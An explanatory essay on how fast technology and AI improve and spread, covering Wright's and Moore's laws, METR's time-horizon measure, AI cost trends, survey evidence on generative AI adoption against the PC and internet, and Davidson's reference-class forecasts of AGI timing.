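In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested both laws on the costs and production of 62 technologies. They forecast later costs from earlier ones and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law "not far behind", according to their abstract, as quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction by a similar amount.

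The choice between Wright's law and Moore's law matters when production speeds up. Suppose production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, so the cost falls by about 11 percent a year. If production starts doubling every eight months, Wright's law implies a fall of 28 percent a year, while Moore's law still implies 11 percent.

### How far ahead a trend is reliable

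Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts are likely to be, using data on 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and the shocks never cancel out completely. In the simplest version, where one year's shock doesn't affect the next, the typical forecast error is roughly:

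error = σ × √(τ + τ²/m)

σ is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of past data. The first term under the root comes from future shocks. The second comes from misjudging the drift, a mistake that repeats every year.

For example, with yearly shocks of about 10 percent and ten years of data, a forecast is typically wrong by about 11 percent after one year, by a factor of 1.6 after ten years and by a factor of 2.2 after twenty. With only five years of data, the ten-year error grows to a factor of 1.7.

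Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from many past dates and found that, after rescaling, the errors for different technologies followed much the same distribution. A forecaster can therefore use the record of other technologies to judge how uncertain a new trend is. But the record omits most failed technologies, because few people keep long series of costs for products that sell poorly.

### The spread of rates

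Measured costs exist for only a few dozen technologies. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, instead used US patents to estimate improvement rates for more than 1,700 areas of technology. They grouped 97 percent of US patents by what the inventions do and the scientific principles they use. They then estimated each group's rate from how central its patents were in the citation network, because earlier research had linked that centrality to how fast performance improved.

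The estimates range from 1.9 percent a year, for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles, to 228.8 percent, for a kind of software that manages computer networks. At the first rate, performance doubles in about 37 years. At the second, it increases 3.3-fold each year if the rate compounds annually, and almost tenfold if it compounds continuously. The rate for Moore's law is 41 percent. Most of the fastest-improving areas are in software.

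These rates are predictions from patents, and nobody directly measured the performance of all the technologies. The predictions are more useful for showing that rates differ enormously than for ranking two areas with close estimates.

### METR's time horizon

The abilities of an AI model have no natural unit that is as easy to count as the components on a chip. METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the length of the tasks a model can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the "50 percent time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate.

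METR pays specialists to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the average time of those who succeed as the length of each task. An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. METR describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

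The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who may need far longer than someone who works on it every day.

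In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and retested 14 models. The doubling times in this table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the formula above converts them to yearly growth.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Growth per year | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
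| Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold | 89 days | 17-fold |

At these rates on the new tasks, a one-hour horizon would grow in two years to about 13, 48 or 300 hours, depending on which models are included. A later starting date is better if the pace has changed, but it leaves fewer models, which makes the trend less certain. Even for the period since 2023, METR's confidence interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to growth of about 11-fold to 5-fold a year.

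The choice of tasks affects the measured rate of improvement almost as much as the choice of period. On the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4, from 2023, fell by 35 and 57 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5, from 2025, rose by 55 percent. Lowering the earlier estimates and raising the later one makes the trend line through them steeper. The trend since 2019 didn't change, partly because METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023.

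These estimates can also change quickly. In August 2025, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was around 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Five months later, METR's figure for the whole period since 2024 was 89 days. Newer models and new tasks both contributed to the difference, and Greenblatt may have fitted the data differently.

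### Long horizons

METR can estimate a model's horizon only if its tests include enough tasks that the model fails. The AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). At one doubling every 131 days, that interval covers about 16 months of progress.

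METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that were supposed to take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, slower than the 17-fold growth in the January table, but the tasks changed again, so the difference doesn't show that progress slowed.

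The update also included tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Critics of the time horizon mostly dispute its level. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls a 50 percent success rate a low bar and notes that horizons are much shorter at 80 percent. METR replies that the two horizons have grown at similar rates, so a stricter standard would shorten the horizon without changing its growth rate much. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. If those people were too slow by the same factor on every task, the doubling time would still be right. If they were too slow mainly on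 the long tasks, METR would have overestimated the growth as well.

Records of real work suggest much shorter horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculates that models could complete research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google 80 percent of the time. Estimates based on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

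At lower success rates, OpenAI's figures show faster growth. In March 2026 its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, succeeded on 23 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they succeeded on 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The length of task they could complete 23 percent of the time had therefore at least roughly doubled in seven months. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved, a problem OpenAI acknowledges, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

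### An index without a doubling time

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. According to a Russian report, OpenAI's own version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year, but that rate is measured from August 2025.

The index has no meaningful doubling time because its zero point is arbitrary. A rise from 150 to 164 is an increase of about 9 percent, but if Epoch AI had added 100 to every score, the same progress would be a rise from 250 to 264, or less than 6 percent. The Celsius scale also has an arbitrary zero, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

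Researchers can still compare how many points the index gained in different periods. Epoch AI found that the best score rose 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. Epoch AI links the change to "reasoning" models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In its table, the best score among models without this training rose from 128.8 points in May 2024 to 135.8 in February 2025, or about 9.5 points a year. That rate is rough, because individual scores are uncertain by several points.

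The claim that the rate of progress almost doubled also assumes that a point represents the same amount of ability anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has this property, and that the index and the time horizon may both show acceleration because they share the same flaws. Epoch AI found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and cautions that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

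Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 130 days. A straight line on Epoch AI's chart would then be an exponential curve on METR's, so whether AI improves "exponentially" depends partly on the unit of measurement.

### The price of a fixed capability

Another approach is to measure how quickly the price of a fixed level of ability falls. This gives a true yearly percentage, but the result depends on what the buyer pays for. AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price per token of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

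In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running AI models on whole benchmarks. The cost of reaching a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and stronger competition, they attributed about a threefold yearly improvement to better algorithms.

The price per token can fall faster than the price per answer because newer models often use more tokens for each answer. Suppose the price of a million tokens falls from $10 to $1, but a typical answer grows from 1,000 tokens to 5,000. The price per token has fallen tenfold, but the price per answer, which matters more to users, has only halved, from 1 cent to half a cent.

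The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on a fixed task and fixed hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024, a 33-fold improvement. That works out to a five- or sixfold gain per year over roughly two years, from better methods alone.

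METR estimated, with much uncertainty, that each 1 percent speedup in training took about 16 hours of human work, worth $2,500. Making training 33 times as fast takes about 350 such steps, which would have cost nearly $900,000 at that rate. The early steps were probably cheaper, because the easiest improvements usually come first.

### Is AI improving faster than Moore's law?

METR's horizon has doubled every few months, while the number of components on a chip doubled every two years. Doubling task length is not the same amount of progress as doubling the number of components, so the shorter doubling time does not mean that AI improves several times faster than Moore's law.

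If a model has a 1 percent chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of a task, it will finish half of all 69-minute tasks. Lowering that chance to 0.5 percent doubles its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, to 138 minutes. An engineer could describe this improvement as a doubling of the horizon, a halving of the error rate, or a rise in reliability from 99 to 99.5 percent per minute. Only the last description makes progress sound slow, and none of the three measures has an obvious counterpart in the number of components on a chip.

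A fairer comparison would use the price of a fixed AI task and the price of a fixed amount of computing, over similar periods. Chips also improved faster at first, so comparing AI's fastest two years with a fifty-year average for chips favors AI. Cheaper computing also helps make AI tasks cheaper, so AI's rate of improvement partly reflects progress in chips.

The comparison must also account for spending. If a company triples its research budget in a year and its models become six times as good on some measure, performance per dollar has only doubled. Similarly, under Wright's law, a technology can improve more in a year simply because people are making more of it.

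Recent progress at Anthropic shows how hard it is to separate these causes. After eleven weeks with the company's internal data, METR researchers estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the scores of Anthropic's models on its version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

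METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that about 80 percent of the current speedup came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Naam, however, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the speedup. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

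## Generative AI against the personal computer and the internet

Better AI models change people's lives only if people use them. Many writers call generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request, the most rapidly adopted technology in history. They rely on early counts of ChatGPT users and on surveys that compare AI with the personal computer and the internet. The surveys are much better evidence than the counts of users of OpenAI's chatbot, but they support a narrower claim.

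### The first 100 million users

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. By early February 2023, the press was reporting that it had gained 100 million users faster than any earlier consumer app. The number came from analysts at the bank UBS, not from OpenAI. They estimated from web-traffic data that about 100 million people used ChatGPT in January.

Epoch AI, like many others, repeats the figure that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. In the foreword to its 2026 report, WIPO gives the time as "just a month", without a source. That is probably a mistake, since the UBS estimate was for ChatGPT's second month.

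UBS also counted users generously. In a table based on press reports, Epoch AI gives ChatGPT 110 million users in January 2024 and 350 million in December 2024. Compared with the UBS figure, this would mean that the number of users grew by a tenth in one year and then tripled in the next, which would be strange. The later figures probably count weekly users, whereas UBS counted anyone who used ChatGPT during the month, including people who tried it only once.

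Popular charts compare the time ChatGPT took to reach 100 million users with the times for Instagram, Spotify, Netflix and sometimes the telephone, but becoming a user required different things in each case. An Instagram user needs only a free account, a Netflix subscriber pays every month, and a telephone user once had to wait for a company to run a wire to the house. Counting only paying subscribers, as for Netflix, ChatGPT had 20 million in April 2025, nearly two and a half years after its release. They made up 4 percent of its users.

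Even among free products, the record is doubtful. Epoch AI names the game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads as possible exceptions, although its figure for Pokémon Go counts downloads rather than monthly users. Threads had an advantage because people could join with their existing Instagram accounts.

A target of 100 million users also favors products that can reach the whole world at once. That number is little more than 1 percent of the people alive today, but it exceeds the entire population of the United States in 1900, which was about 76 million. Measuring the share of a population that uses each technology avoids this problem.

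### A survey modeled on the computer surveys of 1984

Bick, Blandin and Deming measured that share for the United States in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). Since 2020 they had run an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 that copies the structure of the Current Population Survey, the government's main employment survey. In August and November 2024 they added questions about generative AI and received just over 10,000 responses.

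Respondents first read a definition of generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. About a quarter had never heard of it and skipped the other questions. Workers who had heard of it answered "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", and a similar question covered use outside work. The wording follows an October 1984 government survey, in which workers said whether they "directly" used a computer for their job and whether they used one at home.

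The respondents came from a commercial panel of about 15 million volunteers, so they were not a random sample. Bick and colleagues dropped people who rushed through the questions and weighted the rest to match the population. But people who fill in online surveys may be unusually comfortable with technology, and weighting by age or education can't fully correct for that.

Two comparisons suggest that this bias is small. In a different online panel, which could share the same bias, 40.7 percent of respondents used generative AI, compared with 39.6 percent in the original survey. Pew Research Center contacted people by postal address and included those without internet access. It found in February 2024 that 27 percent of adults under 65 had ever used ChatGPT, compared with 29 percent who reported using it in Bick and colleagues' survey. These two results agree less closely than the percentages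 suggest, because the surveys were at least six months apart and "ever used" is a broader criterion.

Bick and colleagues compared the technologies by counting years from each one's first mass-market product. For generative AI this was ChatGPT, released in November 2022. For computers it was the IBM PC, released in August 1981, the first to sell more than a million units. They dated the internet from April 1995, when the National Science Foundation retired its own network and opened the internet to commercial traffic. They chose these dates partly by asking ChatGPT, but the dates are reasonable.

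| Technology and year | Years since mass-market product | Share of workers using it at work | Share of adults using it outside work | Overall share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, 2024 | 2 | 27 percent | 34 percent | 40 percent |
| Computers, 1984 | 3 | 25 percent | 5 percent | 20 percent |
| Internet, 1997 | 2 | no data | no data | 20 percent |

According to the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), an early summary of the results, the internet took about five years and computers about 12 to reach the share that generative AI had reached after two.

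AI's lead over computers came almost entirely from use outside work. People could try ChatGPT free on a device they already owned, whereas the cheapest IBM PC cost more than $1,500. Bick and colleagues accept that low cost probably explains much of the difference. They also warn that similar rates of use at work don't mean the two technologies were equally useful, since an employer who bought computers must have expected substantial benefits from them.

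The 25 percent figure for 1984 also includes some people who did not use personal computers, because the question asked about "a computer". A clerk who typed at a terminal connected to a large central machine could answer yes, and businesses had used such machines since the 1950s. Counting from the IBM PC's release in 1981 therefore makes computer adoption look faster than it was.

### Why 40 percent became 45

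In a June 2025 draft of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick and colleagues reported that nearly 40 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in late 2024. By October 2025 they had raised the figure to 45 percent, and the same figure appears in the 2026 journal version. The reported share of workers who had used AI for their job in the previous week rose from 23 to 27 percent.

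Growth in use can't explain the change, because both versions describe late 2024. The researchers must have changed how they processed or weighted the answers, perhaps including those from people who had never heard of generative AI, but they give no reason in the abstracts. The revision equals about half a year of growth at the pace of their later surveys, which shows how imprecise such figures can be.

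The conclusion about computers at work also changed. In the working paper, the researchers wrote that AI had spread at work "as fast as" the personal computer, but in the journal version they wrote "faster than". The revised survey figures support the stronger claim. In those figures, use of AI at work averaged 32 percent in late 2024, compared with 26.5 percent in the working paper and 25 percent for computers in 1984. In October 2025, the researchers had already raised their AI figures but still wrote "as fast as".

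### Growth since 2024

The newest values come from two quarterly series by Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*.

| Survey | Adults who use generative AI | Workers who use it for their job |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 44.6 percent | 33.3 percent |
| November 2024 | 46.3 percent | 31.0 percent |
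| February 2025 | 48.0 percent | 32.7 percent |
| May 2025 | 51.9 percent | 35.1 percent |
| August 2025 | 54.5 percent | 37.4 percent |
| November 2025 | 55.9 percent | 40.7 percent |
| February 2026 | 57.9 percent | 43.4 percent |
| May 2026 | 61.8 percent | 45.2 percent |

Generative AI reached about 62 percent of working-age adults three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. The internet took about seven years, counting from 1995, to reach 60 percent.

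But most of AI's lead dates from its first two years. Since August 2024 overall use has grown by about 10 percentage points a year, which is fast but not unprecedented. The internet grew by about 8 points a year between 1997 and 2002, and television by about 12 points a year between 1950 and 1954, when each new owner had to buy an expensive set.

Other surveys differ on whether the use of generative AI at work is still growing. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* compares three of them. Gallup also finds an increase, but a survey by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues finds a recent decrease.

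### The AI Index's 53 percent

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, generative AI reached 53 percent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. A comparison of countries directly follows this figure in the economics chapter's summary, so readers could easily take 53 percent for a world figure.

The chart covers only Americans aged 18 to 64. Its data come from a survey by Bick and colleagues, and the four values for 2025 average 52.6 percent.

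The same chapter gives a much lower figure for the United States, 28.3 percent in the second half of 2025. This estimate comes from Microsoft, which measures use in each country largely from data its own software collects. By Microsoft's measure, only Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were above 50 percent, so the world average must have been far below 53 percent.

The gap between 53 and 28 percent may exist because people who rarely use AI still call themselves users, or because Microsoft misses some use of other companies' products. The gap matters for the historical comparison because, if 28 percent is right, AI after three years was about level with the internet, which had reached 20 percent after two years and about 40 percent after five.

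### Other starting dates

The starting date could also be earlier than 2022. OpenAI began offering developers a similar language model, GPT-3, in 2020. GPT-3 used the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that underlies nearly all current language models.

The start date for computers is just as debatable. Bick and colleagues point out that three popular machines, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977, and that counting from then would make computer adoption look slower. Hobbyists could buy a kit even earlier, in 1975.

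A fair comparison should at least start both technologies at a similar stage. The next table pairs the transformer with the microprocessor, the chip that made small computers possible, and pairs GPT-3 with the early personal computers of 1977.

| Start of the clock | Computers, to 25 percent of workers in 1984 | Generative AI, to 33 percent of workers in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Key component or design (1971 and 2017) | 13 years | 7 years |
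| Early products for enthusiasts or developers (1977 and 2020) | 7 years | 4 years |
| First mass-market product (1981 and 2022) | 3 years | 2 years |

AI is faster in every row, even though it had reached a larger share of workers. This result depends on which events are paired, and the resemblance between the transformer and the microprocessor is disputable. Inconsistent starting dates can reverse the result or greatly exaggerate it. Counting AI from the transformer and computers from the IBM PC makes AI look less than half as fast. Counting AI from ChatGPT and computers from the first commercial machines of 1951 makes it look more than fifteen times as fast.

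The comparison with the internet also depends on the start date. AI reached 62 percent in May 2026, almost nine years after the transformer, which is slower than the internet, which took seven years from 1995 to reach 60 percent. But the internet took 33 years if the count starts in 1969, when computers exchanged the first message over its predecessor.

Epoch AI defends 2022 as the start date, arguing that language models before about 2020 were much less useful than today's. It accepts GPT-3 as a possible start, but notes that starting there would add only about two years to the time ChatGPT took to reach 100 million users.

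Epoch AI finds the transformer harder to use as a starting point because Google had reportedly put transformer models into its search engine, which serves billions of people, before ChatGPT. If those searches count as use, AI reached a vast number of people soon after 2017, most of whom didn't know they were using it. Counting from 2017 therefore doesn't necessarily make AI adoption look slow, because the count should also include the use of transformers before ChatGPT.

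### ChatGPT against the historical trend

Based on Epoch AI's trend lines for household goods, a technology introduced in 2022 would reach 10 percent of households in about 8 years and 30 percent in about 10.5 years. Epoch AI estimates that 10 percent of Americans used ChatGPT every week just under two years after its release, and 30 percent about six months later.

This result also holds with the earlier start dates. Counting from GPT-3, reaching the two shares took a little over four years and nearly five, respectively. Counting from the transformer, it took a little over seven years and nearly eight, which is still ahead of the trend, though only slightly at the 10 percent mark.

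The estimated date for reaching 30 percent is probably a few months too early. Epoch AI multiplied ChatGPT's worldwide users by the American share of visits to its website, which it gives as 15.7 percent for March 2025. Applying that share to the 500 million users of April 2025 gives 23 percent of Americans. A delay of a few months makes little difference when the trend predicts more than ten years.

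Comparing ChatGPT with household goods is harder to defend. The trend lines count households, while Epoch AI counted individuals. If anything, this makes AI look slow, because a whole household counts as soon as one member has the product. But a family had to buy a refrigerator or a television, while ChatGPT was free and ran on phones and computers that most families already owned. Epoch AI itself doubts that consumer electronics are the best reference class for ChatGPT.

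### Firms, workers and the labor force

In late 2025, AI adoption in American business was 18, 41 or 78 percent, depending on the unit counted. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, collects these figures from three surveys. The table adds a figure that the AI Index took from the consulting firm McKinsey.

| Unit | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| American firms that use AI | about 18 percent | end of 2025 |
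| American workers who use generative AI for their job | about 41 percent | November 2025 |
| American labor force at firms that use large language models | about 54 percent | November 2025 |
| American labor force at firms that have adopted AI | 78 percent | November 2025 |
| Organizations in McKinsey's worldwide survey | 88 percent | 2025 |

The first four figures can all be roughly right. Suppose 100 firms employ 1,000 people, and the 18 firms with AI are mostly large and employ 780 of those people. If 410 of the 1,000 use AI, then 18 percent of firms have adopted it, 41 percent of workers use it, and 78 percent of workers are at a firm that has it. Allen thinks that differences in units and samples probably explain most of the variation, but that question wording and respondents' knowledge may also matter. The head of a large company may not know what staff do on their own accounts, and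 workers may exaggerate their use because using AI sounds modern.

The surveys can't be combined exactly. If 41 percent of workers use generative AI, 54 percent work at firms with language models, and all the users work at those firms, then about three-quarters of the workers there use it. That seems high, so some people probably use AI at firms whose leaders don't report having adopted it.

Only the 41 percent figure is comparable with the 25 percent of workers who used a computer in 1984. Comparing the 78 percent figure with it would make AI look three times as widespread as computers were then, but much of that difference comes from counting people who never use AI.

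The Census Bureau's 18 percent also reflects a change of wording. TechInformed, a trade news site, reports that until November 2025 the bureau asked whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services", and about 10 percent did. It then broadened the question to "any of its business functions" and started a new series. Joining the two series would make adoption appear to nearly double within a few months. The old series is a sounder measure of growth. It rose by 68 percent in the year to September 2025, from about 6 to 10 percent of firms.

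Payments provide another check on what firms report. Epoch AI found in 2025 that nearly 40 percent of businesses were paying for AI, based on card spending by customers of the finance company Ramp, weighted to match the mix of American industries. Ramp's customers may be early adopters, as Epoch AI acknowledges, so this figure is probably too high for American firms as a whole.

### How much do people use it?

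In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that comparisons of generative AI with the personal computer ignore intensity of use and the cost of getting started. They think people may well have adopted generative AI much more slowly than the personal computer, depending on the measure.

Bick and colleagues collected data that allow a partial test. They asked workers who used AI how many days they had used it in the previous week and for how long on those days, and offered broad ranges as answers. Someone who works five eight-hour days might choose "more than 1 workday" and "between 15 minutes and 1 hour", which could mean anything from half an hour to four hours of use, or about 1 to 10 percent of the working week.

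The national totals are therefore also ranges. On the revised figures, American workers used generative AI for 1 to 7 percent of all work hours in late 2024. *Generative AI in the Labor Market* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 2.0 to 8.1 percent for 2025. The share may have risen, but the ranges overlap too much to be sure.

In the government's 1984 survey, a quarter of workers used a computer. If they averaged more than about two and a quarter hours in an eight-hour day, computers took up more than 7 percent of all work hours, which is above even the highest estimate for AI in 2024. Secretaries and other office staff were among the most frequent users, and many surely spent longer than that at a keyboard. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore plausible for work, but nobody measured the average it depends on.

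The objection is weaker outside work. About 34 percent of adults used AI in 2024, while 5 percent used a computer at home in 1984, so home computer users would have needed to average about seven times as many hours as AI users to match their total. That is possible, since some of them played games for whole evenings, but it is a much larger difference than the objection requires at work.

Hours of use are also an imperfect measure of how much people benefit from a technology. A worker who has AI draft a report in two minutes may gain more than one who spends an hour struggling with a spreadsheet. In Bick and colleagues' survey, workers estimated that AI saved time equal to 1.4 percent of all work hours, which is a large saving if they used it for only a few percent of those hours.

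Nearly 90 percent of generative AI users now use it every week, but only a quarter use it every day, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. In late 2024, Bick and colleagues found that about 82 percent of users used it weekly and 23 percent daily, so the number of users has grown much faster than the share of users who use it daily. If a quarter of the 62 percent of adults who use AI do so every day, only about 15 percent of adults use it daily.

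The amount of text that AI systems process has grown far more than their number of users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2024 that the number of tokens across its systems had risen 50-fold in eleven months, while ChatGPT's users had roughly tripled. Epoch AI calculates that tokens per user may have risen up to 20-fold. But the models may have been giving longer answers, so people may not have been using them 20 times as much.

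### Many jobs, few tasks

Bick, Blandin and colleagues described AI use at work as "widespread but shallow" in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (September 2026). They showed each of nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation, taken from a government-sponsored database. The workers marked which tasks they performed, then which ones they regularly used AI for.

| Share of workers using AI | Occupations above this share | Tasks above this share |
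|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | more than 80 percent | more than 40 percent |
| 50 percent | 40 percent | fewer than 3 percent |
| 70 percent | 16 percent | none |

Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column by the same researchers, reports a usage rate of 87 percent among computer and information research scientists, the highest of any occupation, and 5 percent among animal caretakers, one of the lowest. The highest rate for any single task was 61 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information. In the occupations that use AI most, most workers use it, but for different parts of the job.

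"Shallow" here means that few of the workers who do a task use AI for it. This doesn't directly measure the time they spend using AI, so it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's objection only indirectly. It does show that a single yes-or-no question can miss large differences in AI use, since a worker who uses AI for one task in ten counts the same as one who uses it for all ten.

What AI can do in a job doesn't by itself determine how many workers use it. Researchers who rated jobs by what AI could do predicted that 61 percent of medical secretaries would use it, but only 17 percent do. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes hold back people who handle sensitive records. Special education teachers use AI about twice as much as predicted, perhaps because they have more freedom in how they work.

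Use may deepen as people gain experience. Workers who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, and Bick and colleagues think learning to use it for one purpose makes other uses easier. But people who find AI especially useful are more likely to start early and keep going, so newer users may never use it as much.

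## Forecasting advanced AI from how long earlier technologies took

Forecasters use the history of technology to estimate when AI far more capable than existing systems will arrive. They usually forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) defines as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

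The simplest method is to choose a reference class, the set of past cases most like the new one, and see how long those cases took. Suppose five comparable projects took 20, 40, 75, 100 and 200 years. The median is 75 years, so a forecaster in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, would have expected AGI in about 2031. By 2021 AI research had already lasted longer than the two fastest projects, so the forecaster should use only the other three. Their median is 100 years, which moves the date to 2056. Adding one more project that took 300 years would raise the median to 150 years and move the date to 2106.

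A forecast date is not much use if one extra case shifts it by fifty years. In a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Davidson instead calculated the probability that AGI would arrive by the end of 2036.

### Each year of research as a trial

Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and each year learned only how much effort had gone into AI research and that AGI did not yet exist. Davidson then asked what probability that person should have given to AGI in 2021.

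In the basic version of his method, each year of research is a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. The forecaster starts with an estimate, p, of the chance that the first year will succeed, and lowers it after each failure. After n failed years, the estimated chance for the next year is:

1 / (1/p + n)

The chance of success at some point in the next m years is:

m / (1/p + n + m − 1)

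The formula comes from multiplying the yearly chances of failure. The chance of failing next year is (1/p + n − 1) / (1/p + n), and the chance of failing again the year after is (1/p + n) / (1/p + n + 1). The top of each fraction cancels the bottom of the one before, so the chance of failing in all m years is (1/p + n − 1) / (1/p + n + m − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the formula.

Davidson's central value for p is 1/300. With 64 failed years from 1956 to 2020 and 16 years left until the end of 2036, the chance is:

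16 / (300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379 = 4.2 percent

People often argue that AGI must be far away because researchers have tried for so long without success. Under the formula, this argument carries little weight. With no failures, the chance of success over 16 years would be 16/315, or 5.1 percent, and 64 years of failure lower it by less than one percentage point. Someone who initially expected the project to take centuries should not be very surprised that it didn't succeed in six decades.

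The starting value matters much more. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for cases where we know nothing in advance. Here, the rule amounts to setting p at 1/2. That gives a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036, but it implies that someone in 1956 should have given AGI a 91 percent chance of arriving within ten years. Davidson rejected the rule because ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly.

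### Choosing the past cases

Davidson estimated p from four reference classes. The formula converts each value into a chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036.

| Reference class | Davidson's value for p | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, cautious estimate | 1/300 | 4.2 percent |
| The same class, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 12 percent |
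| High-impact technologies under development in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 9 percent |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 8 percent |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6 percent |

The most relevant class comes from a list of 11 major scientific and technological achievements, which took a median of 75 years to complete. Setting p to 1/76 gives AGI the same median wait and about a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036. But the list includes only projects that succeeded. To adjust for this, Davidson's cautious estimate assumes a 25 percent chance of AGI within the first 100 years, which more than halves the chance of AGI by 2036. The adjustment is a matter of judgment, since nobody has a list of comparable projects that failed.

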